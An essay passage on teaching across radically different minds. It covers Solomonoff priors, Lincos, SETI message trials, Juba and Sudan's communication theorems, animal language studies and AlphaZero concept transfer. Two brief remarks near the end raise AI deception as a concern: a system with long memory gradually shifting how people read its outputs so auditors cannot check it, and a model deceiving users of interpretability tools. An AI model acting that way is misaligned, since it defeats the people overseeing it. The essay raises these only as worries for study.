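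The second computer seems contrived, and Müller looked for a neutral way to show that it is. He proposed that unnatural computers should be harder for other computers to imitate. This test failed when he applied it to all computers, and he argues that every such attempt must fail, because we can always rename the things that the strings describe. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, extends Goodman's point about green and grue to programs. In a "gruesome" language, a program that prints some zeros and then switches to ones is shorter than one that prints only zeros.

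A more encouraging result applies to pupils who can take many corrections. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones higher priors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when some program produces the sequence being predicted, this predictor makes no more wrong predictions than the sequence's complexity in bits. Writing the programs in another language changes that limit only by a constant. So if an ideal alien pupil's language differed from ours by 300 bits, the limit on its mistakes would be at most 300 higher, which a patient teacher could tolerate.

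This holds only for a pupil that watches and predicts. No similar theorem applies to a pupil that must also act, and the wrong language can have drastic consequences for it. For instance, a pupil that strongly expected asking a question to cause a disaster would never ask one, and so would never find out that asking was safe.

No actual pupil could be Solomonoff's ideal predictor either, because no computer can run it. Neth points out that real learners would have to use approximations, and that every approximation a computer can run gives zero probability to some pattern that a computer could produce. He relies on an argument by Putnam, in which a sequence of 0s and 1s is built by always choosing the digit that such a predictor rates less likely to come next. This sequence follows a definite rule, and another predictor might learn it easily, but the original predictor never does better on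 it than someone guessing. Two ideal predictors with different languages would meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition, but two real ones may not, and then they could disagree forever.

A sequence that defeats one particular mind takes some effort to build, so one is unlikely to come up in an alien's lessons. The size of the constant matters more in practice. If one physical theory is 10,000 bits shorter than its rival in our language, and description lengths in the aliens' language differ from ours by only a few hundred bits, the aliens will also find that theory simpler. The invariance theorem therefore gives some support to the hope of agreeing on large theories that explain a lot of data, but almost none to the hope of agreeing on very small ideas such as adding 2, where lessons would have to begin. Minsky's case for agreement on small ideas has to rest on which ideas growing minds come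 across first.

### What efficient reasoners could work out

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, people learn a great deal about aliens before anyone teaches them a word. The average IQ on their Earth is 140 by our standards. One night, stars begin to change at a rate of one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes stop after six weeks, when there have been about four million. By then people have noticed that the pattern nearly repeats at regular intervals, which suggests a picture made of rows.

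The two best theories are that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it describes a kind of computer program. A second picture, which arrives ten years later, fits small movements in the five-dimensional space. The third picture leads to a major revision of the physics, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look much as people expect. Millennia later, people realise that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, which are trying to teach them to say "rock".

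Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. But the people in the story succeed because they begin with priors that suit the message:

- They expect simple laws. They search for simple equations, and everyone knows that complicated models fitted to the whole message are "probably worthless".
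- They expect neighbouring parts of a picture to be alike, and choose the way of reading the signals that makes them so.
- They expect the senders to have evolved, which lets their evolutionary psychologists guess at how the senders think.

The people in the story do test some of this. Bright students who have seen only the first 32 rows of a picture try to predict the other 224, and the best models do well. But a model in which the laws change after the seventh picture would have passed the same tests up to then. The people in the story ignore such models for the same reason we ignore grue, and they would have been wrong if the laws of the senders' world had changed in that way.

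Yudkowsky's account of the theoretical limit on learning allows for this. On average, one bit of data can at best rule out half of the remaining probability, and a learner can learn nothing from it about a quantity that is uncorrelated with it "across the probable worlds you imagine". By this measure, about ten well-chosen bits could overcome odds of 900 to 1. The 500 sums below 1000 contain no such bits, because they look the same in all the worlds the learner is trying to tell apart. Greater intelligence would not help, since the learner in the table was already using its evidence perfectly.

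The psychology in the story is less convincing than the physics. People can keep checking their equations against new pictures, but for a very long time they have no way to check their guesses about what the senders want.

Extraterrestrials from our own universe would be easier to teach in one respect. The tentacled creatures live under different physical laws, whereas any real alien's ancestors would have evolved under the same laws as ours. Evolution tends to eliminate animals that expect the ground to give way after the thousandth step, so over millions of years it would have shaped both species' expectations much as shared evidence shapes a Bayesian learner's. A teacher could therefore reasonably expect an alien to share her priors about falling stones.

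## Can lessons work without a shared language?

A teacher and an alien who both know how stones fall can begin their lessons with a stone if they are in the same place. If they can communicate only by radio, the teacher can't drop a stone in front of the alien, point at it or frown at a mistake, and she may wait decades for an answer. Some researchers have therefore designed lessons that need no reply. Others have asked what a pupil could learn by sending questions and checking the replies.

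### Freudenthal's arithmetic

Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, published Lincos in 1960. Minsky thought it might work on aliens. *Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980), a shorter account for general readers, began with arithmetic because a sender can show numbers by radio, using three pulses as an example of three.

He first considered sending "four pulses, POF, two pulses, RIK, six pulses", where POF and RIK are new words. The receiver should conclude that POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". But the signal could also mean "four equals two subtracted from six", with POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from". This reading fits every other sum of the same form, including the squeaks and buzzes of Minsky's imaginary pupil. A pupil could therefore complete any number of new sums correctly while misunderstanding both words.

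Freudenthal called this a false start. He proposed instead to introduce one new word at a time. He would send four pulses, then RIK, then four more pulses, repeat this with other numbers, and bring in "plus" only once the meaning of RIK was clear.

Even then, RIK could mean "is no greater than". No true equation can rule this out, because equal numbers are also no greater than each other. A human would probably reject this meaning by guessing that a teacher who intended it would have included an example like 4 and 7. Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, argues that Lincos depends throughout on such guesses about the teacher's intentions. Examples of "=" with the numbers from 1 to 5 don't strictly justify using it with 6. The receiver will extend it to 6 only if it assumes that somebody sent the examples to convey something general.

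Later lessons leave similar gaps:

| What Freudenthal sends | What he means | Another reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 and so on, then 3 + A = A + 3 | A stands for any number | A is the name of one more number |
| "x + 2 = 7", a new word, "x = 5" | The first statement implies the second | The two statements mean the same |
| DUR, a long dash, "equals", SEC, a number | The dash lasts that many seconds | Sending the dash took that many units of energy |
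| The name Ha, a new word, the name Hi, a question | Ha puts the question to Hi | Ha hears the question from Hi |

More examples can close some of these gaps. If the new word in the second row also appeared between "x = 3" and "x is less than 5", it could not mean that the two statements were the same. Freudenthal also has a clock tick in the background for the rest of the course. It keeps counting seconds when nothing else is being transmitted, which should correct a receiver that had taken the seconds for units of energy.

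The word for "and so on" is harder to teach. Freudenthal called it the key to all mathematics and taught it with fractions whose digits repeat forever, such as a third, which is 0.010101... in binary. But he could send only finitely many digits before the new word. A receiver that continued patterns the way the pupil who wrote 1004 did would learn a different meaning for the word and misunderstand everything Freudenthal built on it.

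### Ha, Hi and Ho

Freudenthal taught the third part of the course, on behaviour, with a kind of radio play. His characters can only talk, because he has no words for movement yet, and they talk about mathematics because the receiver knows no other subject. Ha asks Hi which number makes 2x equal to 5. Hi says 5/2, and Ha says a word that means "good".

Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* quotes another scene from the 1960 book, in which Ha asks which number makes 4x equal to 10. Ha calls 10/4 bad, although it is true, then rejects 1/4, which is false, and finally accepts 5/2. Ha wanted the fraction in its lowest terms, so the receiver has to work out that approval is different from truth. This makes Ha's corrections less useful as evidence. If Hi answered that 3 equals 2 + 2 and Ha said "bad", a receiver that still read "equals" as "is no greater than" could decide that the answer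 was true but not good enough.

Freudenthal moved quickly from here. When Hi learns of an event without being told, Ha says that Hi "perceived" it. A new character, Ba, notices events and makes noises but can't count or speak, and the others class Ba as an animal. The characters make promises, refuse requests and learn that some ways of asking are more polite than others. They play a game in which they take turns adding a number from one to ten, and the first to pass a hundred wins. Eventually Ha asks Ho to forget something he has overheard, and Ho says that he will try, but that people most easily forget what they would like to remember.

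An alien probably couldn't follow all of this unless it already knew what promising and forgetting were. Bassi points out that people normally learn a language either through one they already know or among speakers who smile, frown, point and respond to them. A Lincos receiver has neither. It can recognise Ha's "good" as approval only if it has some experience of approving. Bassi thinks the receiver would also need a language of its own that handled context and implication much as ours do, and would have to understand without explanation that a longer pause marks a bigger break.

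Freudenthal said at the outset that he was assuming his receivers would resemble humans in their mental abilities, though not necessarily in their bodies. His course might teach human words to such beings, but it gives no grounds for thinking that every mind able to reason could learn them.

The fourth part, on space and motion, is more likely to work because the receiver can compare it with its own physics. In it, two characters are in different places if they perceive the same event at different times, and the distance between them is proportional to the delay. Freudenthal then gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, so any physicist could work out the length of a metre. He planned a second volume on matter, the Earth, life and more behaviour, but it never appeared.

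### Messages to receive and messages to run

In October 2017, METI International, an organisation that promotes sending messages to extraterrestrials, transmitted a tutorial from Norway towards a planet that might be habitable, orbiting Luyten's Star. The star is about 12 light years away, so no answer could reach Earth before the 2040s. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos II* reports a talk about the project by METI's president, Douglas Vakoch. The tutorial goes from counting and arithmetic to geometry and trigonometry, and uses these to describe the radio waves that carry it. The receiver can therefore check the description against the signal itself, much as Freudenthal's receiver can time a dash.

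CosmicOS, a project by the programmer Paul Fitzpatrick, gives the receiver more to check. *Coding for contact* presents a message of 303,242 symbols in an alphabet of four. The message begins with mathematics and logic, uses them to define a programming language, and then sends programs for the receiver to run. Later parts use simulations and a version of Freudenthal's radio play. Fitzpatrick explained in CosmicOS (2014) that he wanted simulations to describe enough of a world to talk about, without revealing real information about ours. The message now has a section on real chemistry, but it covers hydrogen, water and ammonia, which aliens presumably already know about.

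Running a program can expose a misunderstanding. Suppose a message contains a program that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to a given number, and the message gives 120 as the result for 5. A receiver that had confused multiplication with addition would get 15 and would know, without asking anybody, that it had made a mistake.

A program could act as the teacher. *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (McConnell 2004) notes that programs built from a small set of instructions may interact with their users in real time. A Lincos receiver can only listen while Ha corrects Hi, but a program could set the receiver sums and correct its answers without waiting for a signal to reach Earth. The introduction to a later essay, *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell 2021), raises the question of whether such a program might be complex enough to become conscious when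 the receiver ran it. Before any lesson could begin, the receiver would have to learn the programming language by guessing from fixed examples, and be willing to run a stranger's software.

### Trials on human readers

The astronomer Frank Drake tested an early picture message on nine colleagues from a 1961 conference. One of them, Bernard Oliver, replied with a string of binary digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had evidently seen that Drake's message was a picture, but even an educated human could hardly interpret it. About a year later, an engineer found the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers and deciphered it.

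Busch and Reddick (2009), in *Testing SETI Message Designs*, ran a blind test of a message more like Lincos. Michael Busch wrote about 75,000 bits of it and repeated the content three times on average. Rachel Reddick received a copy with the first 10 to 20 per cent missing and small gaps later on, as if she had tuned in late. She worked mostly with pencil and paper:

1. She noticed that two strings of digits occurred far more often than any others, in almost equal numbers, and guessed that they were opening and closing brackets.
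2. Inside the brackets, she found one symbol that always had the same number on both sides and another that had different numbers. These were "equals" and "does not equal".
3. From there she worked out the arithmetic, and then the physical constants, such as how many times heavier a proton is than an electron. She found this move from mathematics to physics the hardest part.
4. She recognised the formulas for water, hydrogen and oxygen, and used them to decode the rest of the chemistry faster than Busch had intended.
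5. The final blocks described the Sun and its planets, including one with a good deal of oxygen in its atmosphere.

She needed about twelve hours in all. Five undergraduates also tried the message for up to an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of those also found "equals", "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

Reddick's success shows that the message was consistent and contained enough clues for someone like her. She and Busch had both studied physics, and she already knew what the Sun is made of and that the message wasn't a picture. Shared knowledge can even make up for a sender's mistakes. The decoded text they published gives the mathematical constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but anyone who remembers *e* from school can see what Busch meant. An alien would have to work it out from the next lines, which give the correct value for *e* squared.

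*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a much larger trial. In April 2016, Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on social media as if they had come from a star 50 light years away. The number of digits is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The early pages show a counting sequence and a list of prime numbers. Later ones show an alien, its transmitter and its home, with numbers above each picture for size and age. Heller asked six questions, such as how tall the aliens typically are (2.45 metres) and how long they live (180 years).

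Within six weeks he had received 66 correct solutions from 71 people, two of them still at school. About half the solutions were independent, and the rest had help from online discussion and spoilers.

The questions helped readers by telling them that the message gave a height and a lifetime. Heller acknowledges that readers might not have interpreted the numbers that way without the questions. Some readers also found meanings he hadn't intended. Many thought the time shown above a picture of a wave was the wave's period, but it was how long the message had been travelling. One pointed out that 359 is the largest prime below the number of degrees in a circle, which was a coincidence.

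The two studies also differ in their use of pictures. Busch and Reddick avoided them because humans may be unusually good at reading them. Reddick had solved part of an earlier picture message just by changing the width of her text editor window. Heller used pictures because he thought symbols alone could never show what they stood for. Both concerns are reasonable, and no test on Earth can settle whether aliens would see a picture in a row of digits. As Heller says, a realistic trial would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently.

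### A pupil that can ask

The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan complained that Freudenthal never stated exactly what he assumed about his receivers, or how many examples would make a concept obvious. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they studied a pupil who can ask questions, and defined success as the pupil getting what he wants.

The pupil, Bob (the *user*), wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him. Alice (the *server*), an extraterrestrial, can work out the answer, but they share no language. Alice is a *helpful server* if some efficient way of talking to her produces the right answer at least two times in three, whatever anyone has said to her before. Bob knows only that such a way exists. The condition about earlier messages excludes, for instance, an Alice who reverses her answers according to secret coin tosses, because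 Bob couldn't learn from her without knowing the tosses.

The questions come from a class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve these using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, though it may need an enormous amount of time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. This problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any in the class, because every other PSPACE problem can be quickly translated into a case of it.

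Juba and Sudan proved that for every PSPACE-complete problem, there is a single method by which Bob can get the answers from any helpful server. It works roughly like this:

1. Bob lists every possible strategy, meaning every program for turning his questions into signals and the replies into answers.
2. He tries each strategy for a limited time, then goes back to the earlier ones with more time while adding new ones. A strategy that never finishes can't hold up the rest.
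3. Whenever a strategy seems to produce an answer, he uses the same strategy to cross-examine Alice about it.
4. If the answer survives, he accepts it. Otherwise he moves on.

The cross-examination is an *interactive proof*, which lets someone check an answer he could never have found himself. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, although he still can't see the difference.

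In 1990, computer scientists found that a questioner with limited computing power can check any answer to a PSPACE problem by asking follow-up questions. Because Alice can solve a PSPACE-complete problem, Bob can translate each follow-up question into a case of that problem and ask her to solve it. If his strategy for communicating with her is wrong, her replies will usually become nonsense and fail his checks. If they happen to form a correct proof, the answer is still correct.

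### Trying every password

Bob may need a very long time to find a strategy that works. Each bit added to the length of the shortest working strategy doubles the number of candidates of that length. There are about 1.1 trillion strategies of 40 bits, which is only enough to store five letters of ordinary text. At a thousand a second, Bob would need about 35 years to try them all. If Alice lived near Luyten's Star and he waited for her reply to each, he would need nearly 2,000 times the age of the universe.

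Juba and Sudan proved that no cleverer method can avoid this in general. Imagine a family of Alices who each ignore every message that doesn't begin with a particular password. Each is helpful, because someone who knew her password would get the right answers. But her silence tells Bob nothing except that his last guess was wrong, so he has to keep guessing. (The proof assumes that PSPACE problems have no quick solution that would let Bob do without Alice. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

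An alien that wanted to teach would be unlikely to demand a password. Juba and Sudan hoped that faster methods might work for a narrower class of servers, and they later found such a class. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2011) supposes that user and server each have beliefs about which ways of communicating are natural. If those beliefs overlap even slightly, the two can succeed much faster. Interaction therefore doesn't remove the need for similar prior beliefs. A pupil can in theory succeed eventually without them, but having them might let it succeed within a lifetime.

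### Knowing when it has worked

Oded Goldreich joined Juba and Sudan to extend the model to other goals in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2012). They used the term *sensing* for the user's ability to tell whether the goal is being met. Bob's cross-examination is one kind of sensing. Another is looking in the tray to see whether an unfamiliar printer has printed a page. Sensing must not keep indicating success while the user is failing, and it must indicate success with at least one strategy. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan proved that a user whose sensing meets both conditions can overcome the initial lack of a common language, and that in some settings no user can do so without such sensing.

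The 2007 paper shows why a user who can't check answers may fail. Bob can no longer rely on cross-examination for problems outside PSPACE. Whatever method he uses, Juba and Sudan can describe an Alice who misleads him but would answer truthfully if his questions began with enough zeros. They require more zeros than would fit in any message he sends before he accepts a false answer. Alice still counts as helpful because someone who used enough zeros could learn from her.

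This limits which lessons the theorem applies to. The chain in *Project Hail Mary* gave Grace and Rocky a form of sensing. But a human who offered an alien condolences couldn't tell whether they had helped unless he knew what a comforted alien looks like.

### Getting the answer without learning the language

Juba and Sudan say that Bob's success does not show that he has learned Alice's language. He has found a program that produces correct answers, but he may understand it no better than the chess child understood the instructions that led him to checkmate. Alice may have learned nothing about Bob. The argument from teaching requires each side to teach the other, so even great success by Bob would meet only part of that requirement.

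Two parties could also talk for years without noticing a systematic mistake. Juba and Sudan imagine that Bob's dictionary swaps "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and every other related pair. Both sides would find the conversation sensible. They could discover this mistake through physics, because some radioactive decays distinguish left from right, but other swaps might have no such test. Juba and Sudan count an exchange as successful if no participant could tell it from a success. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants an answer, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know what Alice thinks.

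They do suggest a way for equals to begin to understand each other. Bob sends Alice a rule that is easy to apply but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. He asks her to choose the primes at random, send the product, and send the primes later. He can't find the primes from the product, but he can easily check them once she sends them. If she keeps getting this right, she has at least understood the instruction to apply his rule. They propose introducing the exchange as a game with the words "If we manage to play this, we can become friends."

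This is closer to teaching, since Bob can send a new rule each time and see whether Alice applies it correctly. It would give them common ground about computation, but they would still need another way to check what either meant by "friends".

### Rules that change with every message

Freudenthal's receiver can learn RIK because RIK means the same thing each time. *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a University of Oxford article by a doctoral student in computer science, questions whether alien languages must be so stable. The student has developed a formal account of "self-modifying communication", in which messages also change the rules for interpreting later messages.

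One imaginary version uses repetition. When a sender transmits "I like like", the receiver takes the second "like" as a cue to work out what the sender would probably have said next. Both then update their shared model of the conversation, so the next repetition may call for a different completion. They could follow this easily, but an outside listener might hear only noise. The student thinks such a system could suit creatures with unusually direct access to one another's internal states. It would also be compact, because the same signal would carry both a message and a change to the code.

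Juba and Sudan's theorem may not cover an alien like this. The same strategy must work on a helpful server whatever anyone has said to it before, but each of Bob's failed attempts could change the alien's rules, so a strategy that would have worked on his first try might fail on his tenth. The theorem could apply again if the alien recognised a signal to start afresh.

The student also has doubts about the idea. One misheard signal would corrupt the interpretation of everything after it, a serious weakness for messages crossing noisy interstellar space. AI agents that develop their own ways of communicating in simulations tend to settle on fixed conventions, so stability may be a requirement of reliable communication rather than just a human preference. The student doesn't claim that any aliens or present AI systems communicate this way. The worry about AI is that a system with a long memory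 could gradually change how a person interprets its outputs, which would make the system hard to check for an auditor who assumed fixed meanings.

An outsider can also sometimes work out rules that change. The German Enigma machine used a different substitution for each letter of a message, but Allied codebreakers could read its messages because the changes depended on wiring that stayed the same. The repetition language also has a constant rule for changing its rules, and a patient listener who had heard the conversation from the beginning might discover it. If nothing stayed the same at any level, it is hard to see how the aliens could understand one another.

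A teacher can also help by keeping the rules fixed during a lesson, as adults do when they repeat "ball" to a baby. An alien that had never used a fixed word might not think to do this, and it might take our repetition of RIK as an instruction to guess what comes next.

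## What teaching animals and AI systems has shown

In a British Academy lecture, *In Defence of Objectivity* (1973), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse suggested that some cultures might think in ways so foreign to hers that she understood her dog, or even her chrysanthemums, better than the people in them. *Radical Alternatives* (1983), an article in *New Blackfriars*, replies that by "understanding" her dog Hesse meant only that she could teach him tricks and predict his visible behaviour. By that standard, a foreign people would be unintelligible to her if they behaved so unpredictably that she couldn't teach them anything.

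The standard is too easy to meet in the dog's case, because someone can train a dog to sit and still have no idea what the dog makes of sitting. It may also be too strict for people, since a traveller who can't predict what mourners will do next can still understand that they are at a funeral. A trick may be the result of training alone, so it is weak evidence about either mind. It is better evidence when a pupil applies a lesson to new cases, and researchers have looked for this in animals, people and AI systems.

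### Alex the parrot

In 1977 the American scientist Irene Pepperberg bought a year-old African grey parrot from a pet shop and named him Alex. Earlier researchers had tried to teach birds words by giving them food for the right sounds, with little success. Pepperberg adapted a method from the German ethologist Dietmar Todt, in which the bird watches two people:

1. One person holds up something the bird wants, such as a key, and asks the other what it is.
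2. The other says "key", gets the key and plays with it.
3. Sometimes the second person gives a wrong answer. The first then scolds them and hides the key.
4. The two people swap roles, so the bird sees that either of them can ask or answer.
5. The bird has a turn, and gets the key if he says something close to "key".

The second person is both a model for the bird and a rival for the key. Pepperberg used the object itself as the reward because a bird that got a nut for every right answer might think "key" was a way of asking for nuts.

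Alex was in much the same position as the receiver of Freudenthal's radio play, who overhears Ha questioning Hi, except that Alex could see the key and could see when somebody was displeased. This seems to have mattered a lot. When Pepperberg later tried audio and video recordings of such lessons on other grey parrots, they did not learn to use the words, although they learned other words from two people in the room. The result may not carry over from parrots to radio astronomers, but this is one of the few tests of whether a pupil can learn first words by listening in from a distance, and it was discouraging.

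Over thirty years Alex learned to name about fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. He answered roughly 80 per cent of test questions correctly. In tests that Pepperberg published in 1987, he saw two objects and heard either "What's same?" or "What's different?" For a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, the answer to the second question is "colour". He had to name the respect in which the objects differed, so naming something he saw, such as "green", would have been wrong. He answered about 70 to 77 per cent of questions correctly with familiar objects, and 82 to 85 per cent with objects that were new to him. He may have paid more attention to the new ones because he got to play with them afterwards.

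In another test he looked at a tray of red and blue keys and toy trucks, mixed together, and answered questions such as "How many blue key?" He gave the right number 83 per cent of the time.

Skeptics of these results often mentioned Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when his questioner's posture relaxed. Pepperberg guarded against such cues by having her parrot Alex tested by someone who had not taught him that topic. In many tests she also sat with her back to him and repeated what she heard him say before she knew what was on the tray. These precautions make it unlikely that he was reading his answers from people's faces.

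The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a different objection. In the 1970s he had raised a chimpanzee, Nim, who learned about 125 signs. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often just repeating what his teachers had signed a moment earlier. He thought Alex's answers were also rote, and pointed out that the bird always had something in front of him to guide his response.

That is true of nearly all the tests, but it is also true of a child naming colours in a picture book. It matters more whether Alex could give answers that nobody had taught him. In one good example, Pepperberg asked him which colour there were three of, and he kept answering "five", although the tray held no group of five. She eventually asked him which colour there were five of, and he said "none". He had learned to use this word when nothing was the same, or nothing was different, about two objects,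 but nobody had taught him to use it for a missing quantity.

The other example comes from a study that Pepperberg published with the psychologist Susan Carey in 2012, after Alex's death. Alex could already say how many things were in a group of up to six, and could name the printed numerals 1 to 6. He then learned the names of the numerals 7 and 8, and that they come after 6 in that order. Without any lesson on how many things these numerals stood for, he used the right names for groups of seven and eight. A bird that had only memorised answers could not have done this. In this narrow area Alex had been taught and not merely trained, though Terrace may still be right that he had no language.

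Alex's success gives a little hope that we could understand aliens, since the ancestors of birds and humans separated more than 300 million years ago. The anthropologist Douglas Raybeck was more pessimistic. He concluded from his research on communication between species that talking to extraterrestrials would be harder than people imagined, because language depends on specific structures in the human brain and aliens would have evolved differently (Hamilton College, 2000). Alex managed without those structures, but he belonged to a social species, could make human sounds and liked playing with things. It is hard to see how Pepperberg's method could have worked on a creature that didn't mind a rival getting the key.

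The teaching also went mostly one way, so Pepperberg learned what Alex could do with English words but not what grey parrots say to each other. Even his mistakes needed interpreting. After doing the same test many times, he sometimes gave every answer except the right one. Pepperberg took this for boredom, which is plausible, but she could not have learned it from his score.

### Kanzi's 72 per cent

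Kanzi, a bonobo, also learned by watching someone else's lessons. In the early 1980s the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard, with little progress. When his mother went away, Kanzi already knew many of the symbols, though nobody had taught him. He also seemed to understand a good deal of spoken English.

Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues tested this with 660 spoken requests, which they also gave to Alia, a two-year-old girl. Many requests were odd enough that Kanzi could not have seen anyone carry them out before. In some trials the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror, and the people in the room with Kanzi wore headphones so that they couldn't help him. The researchers reported in 1993 that he responded correctly to 72 per cent of the requests and Alia to 66 per cent.

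Critics replied that Kanzi could often have succeeded by knowing a few words and doing the obvious thing, since there is only one sensible way to combine "take", "snake" and "outdoors". Savage-Rumbaugh had therefore included pairs of requests in which the two items swapped places. When she asked Kanzi to put the tomato in the oil, he did so. When she asked him to put some oil in the tomato, he poured oil into a bowl with the tomato in it. The researchers counted this as correct, which was generous but reasonable, since he had evidently noticed the word order.

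In 2017, the linguist Robert Truswell reexamined the published data and found that Kanzi struggled with requests that joined two things with "and". When asked to give Rose the water and the toy dog, Kanzi gave her only the dog. He got about 22 per cent of such requests right, while Alia got 68 per cent. Truswell thinks Kanzi could use word order but could not treat "the water and the doggie" as a single unit made of smaller ones, which is a basic feature of human grammar.

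If Truswell is right, Kanzi and Alia had similar scores for different reasons, much as the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 agrees with his teacher for the first 500 steps. The totals alone would suggest that the ape understood English slightly better than the child. The difference shows up in one kind of request, which made up only a small part of the test, and a human teaching an alien would not know in advance which kind of request would reveal such a difference.

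Nearly everything Kanzi said with his keyboard was a request. He rarely told people anything besides what he wanted, which counts against him as a partner in mutual teaching.

### What the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in the program that chess players did not have, and to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

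The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can use to solve new problems. To find candidate concepts, they took a position and compared the network's internal activity along the line of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. They looked for the simplest pattern that was stronger at every step of the chosen line.

They then checked whether the candidates were teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the pupil. For a given candidate, the pupil at first picked the same move as its teacher less than a fifth of the time. It then studied some positions that exemplified the candidate, and the researchers tested it on others. It improved much more than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games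 could account for them too well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
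| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and only then retreated it to that square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Human players learn early not to make such exchanges except for an immediate gain, but AlphaZero made this one for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. He described one idea in the second puzzle as "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have prior biases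 about which ideas are relevant in a position, and that AlphaZero has different ones. If they are right, this is a mild case of a learner whose priors make the right answer hard to see.

The study shows that strong players can learn something from a machine's choices that they had not learned from other people, but what they learned is less clear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. For comparison, they also had the machine pupil study random positions, but they had no similar comparison group of grandmasters. Finding AlphaZero's move also doesn't prove that a player chose it for the same reason AlphaZero did. The researchers themselves found it hard to say exactly what the positions for one concept had in common.

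The method could not have revealed a concept that humans cannot learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. McGinn could accept every result in the study and still say that the discarded concepts included the really alien ones.

### Machines that state the rule

The grandmasters saw examples but were not told any principle. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard for machine learning, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends it for AI systems that do research. A weak learner only gets better at predicting. A strong learner can also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. An "ultra-strong" learner can also communicate it to people well enough that they can use it correctly.

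Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind. Their participants could not work out a relation from examples but could apply it after reading a definition that a program had found. The four-year-olds who learned that water can serve as a tool did something very similar.

People can also pass on what they learn from a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), groups of people played a game in which players could earn more by deliberately accepting some losses. In some groups, the first generation of learners could watch machine players that had discovered this strategy. Each later generation learned from the one before. By the fourth generation, whose players had no direct contact with a machine, these groups still earned more than the others. The strategy was simple enough for people to teach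 each other, but learning a game strategy is much less than understanding a machine's whole way of seeing things.

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, wants AI systems to take a more active part in such lessons. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models that track what a user knows and where she is confused, and use this to help her understand the model. For example, a model might detect that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and design puzzles just beyond her current ability. The approach borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

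The proposal would make the lessons more like those in the argument from teaching, since each side would form a picture of the other. Kim and colleagues accept that it depends on the model's cooperation and may be the wrong tool for a model that is trying to deceive people. They also expect it to be hard to test, because the user's replies are part of the method and every conversation will go differently. A user might think she understood the model when she didn't. To find out, someone would have to check whether she could predict what it did next.

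### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems divide up the world differently and need new words to talk about it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, to remind people that the machine's category probably differs from ours in ways nobody has noticed yet.

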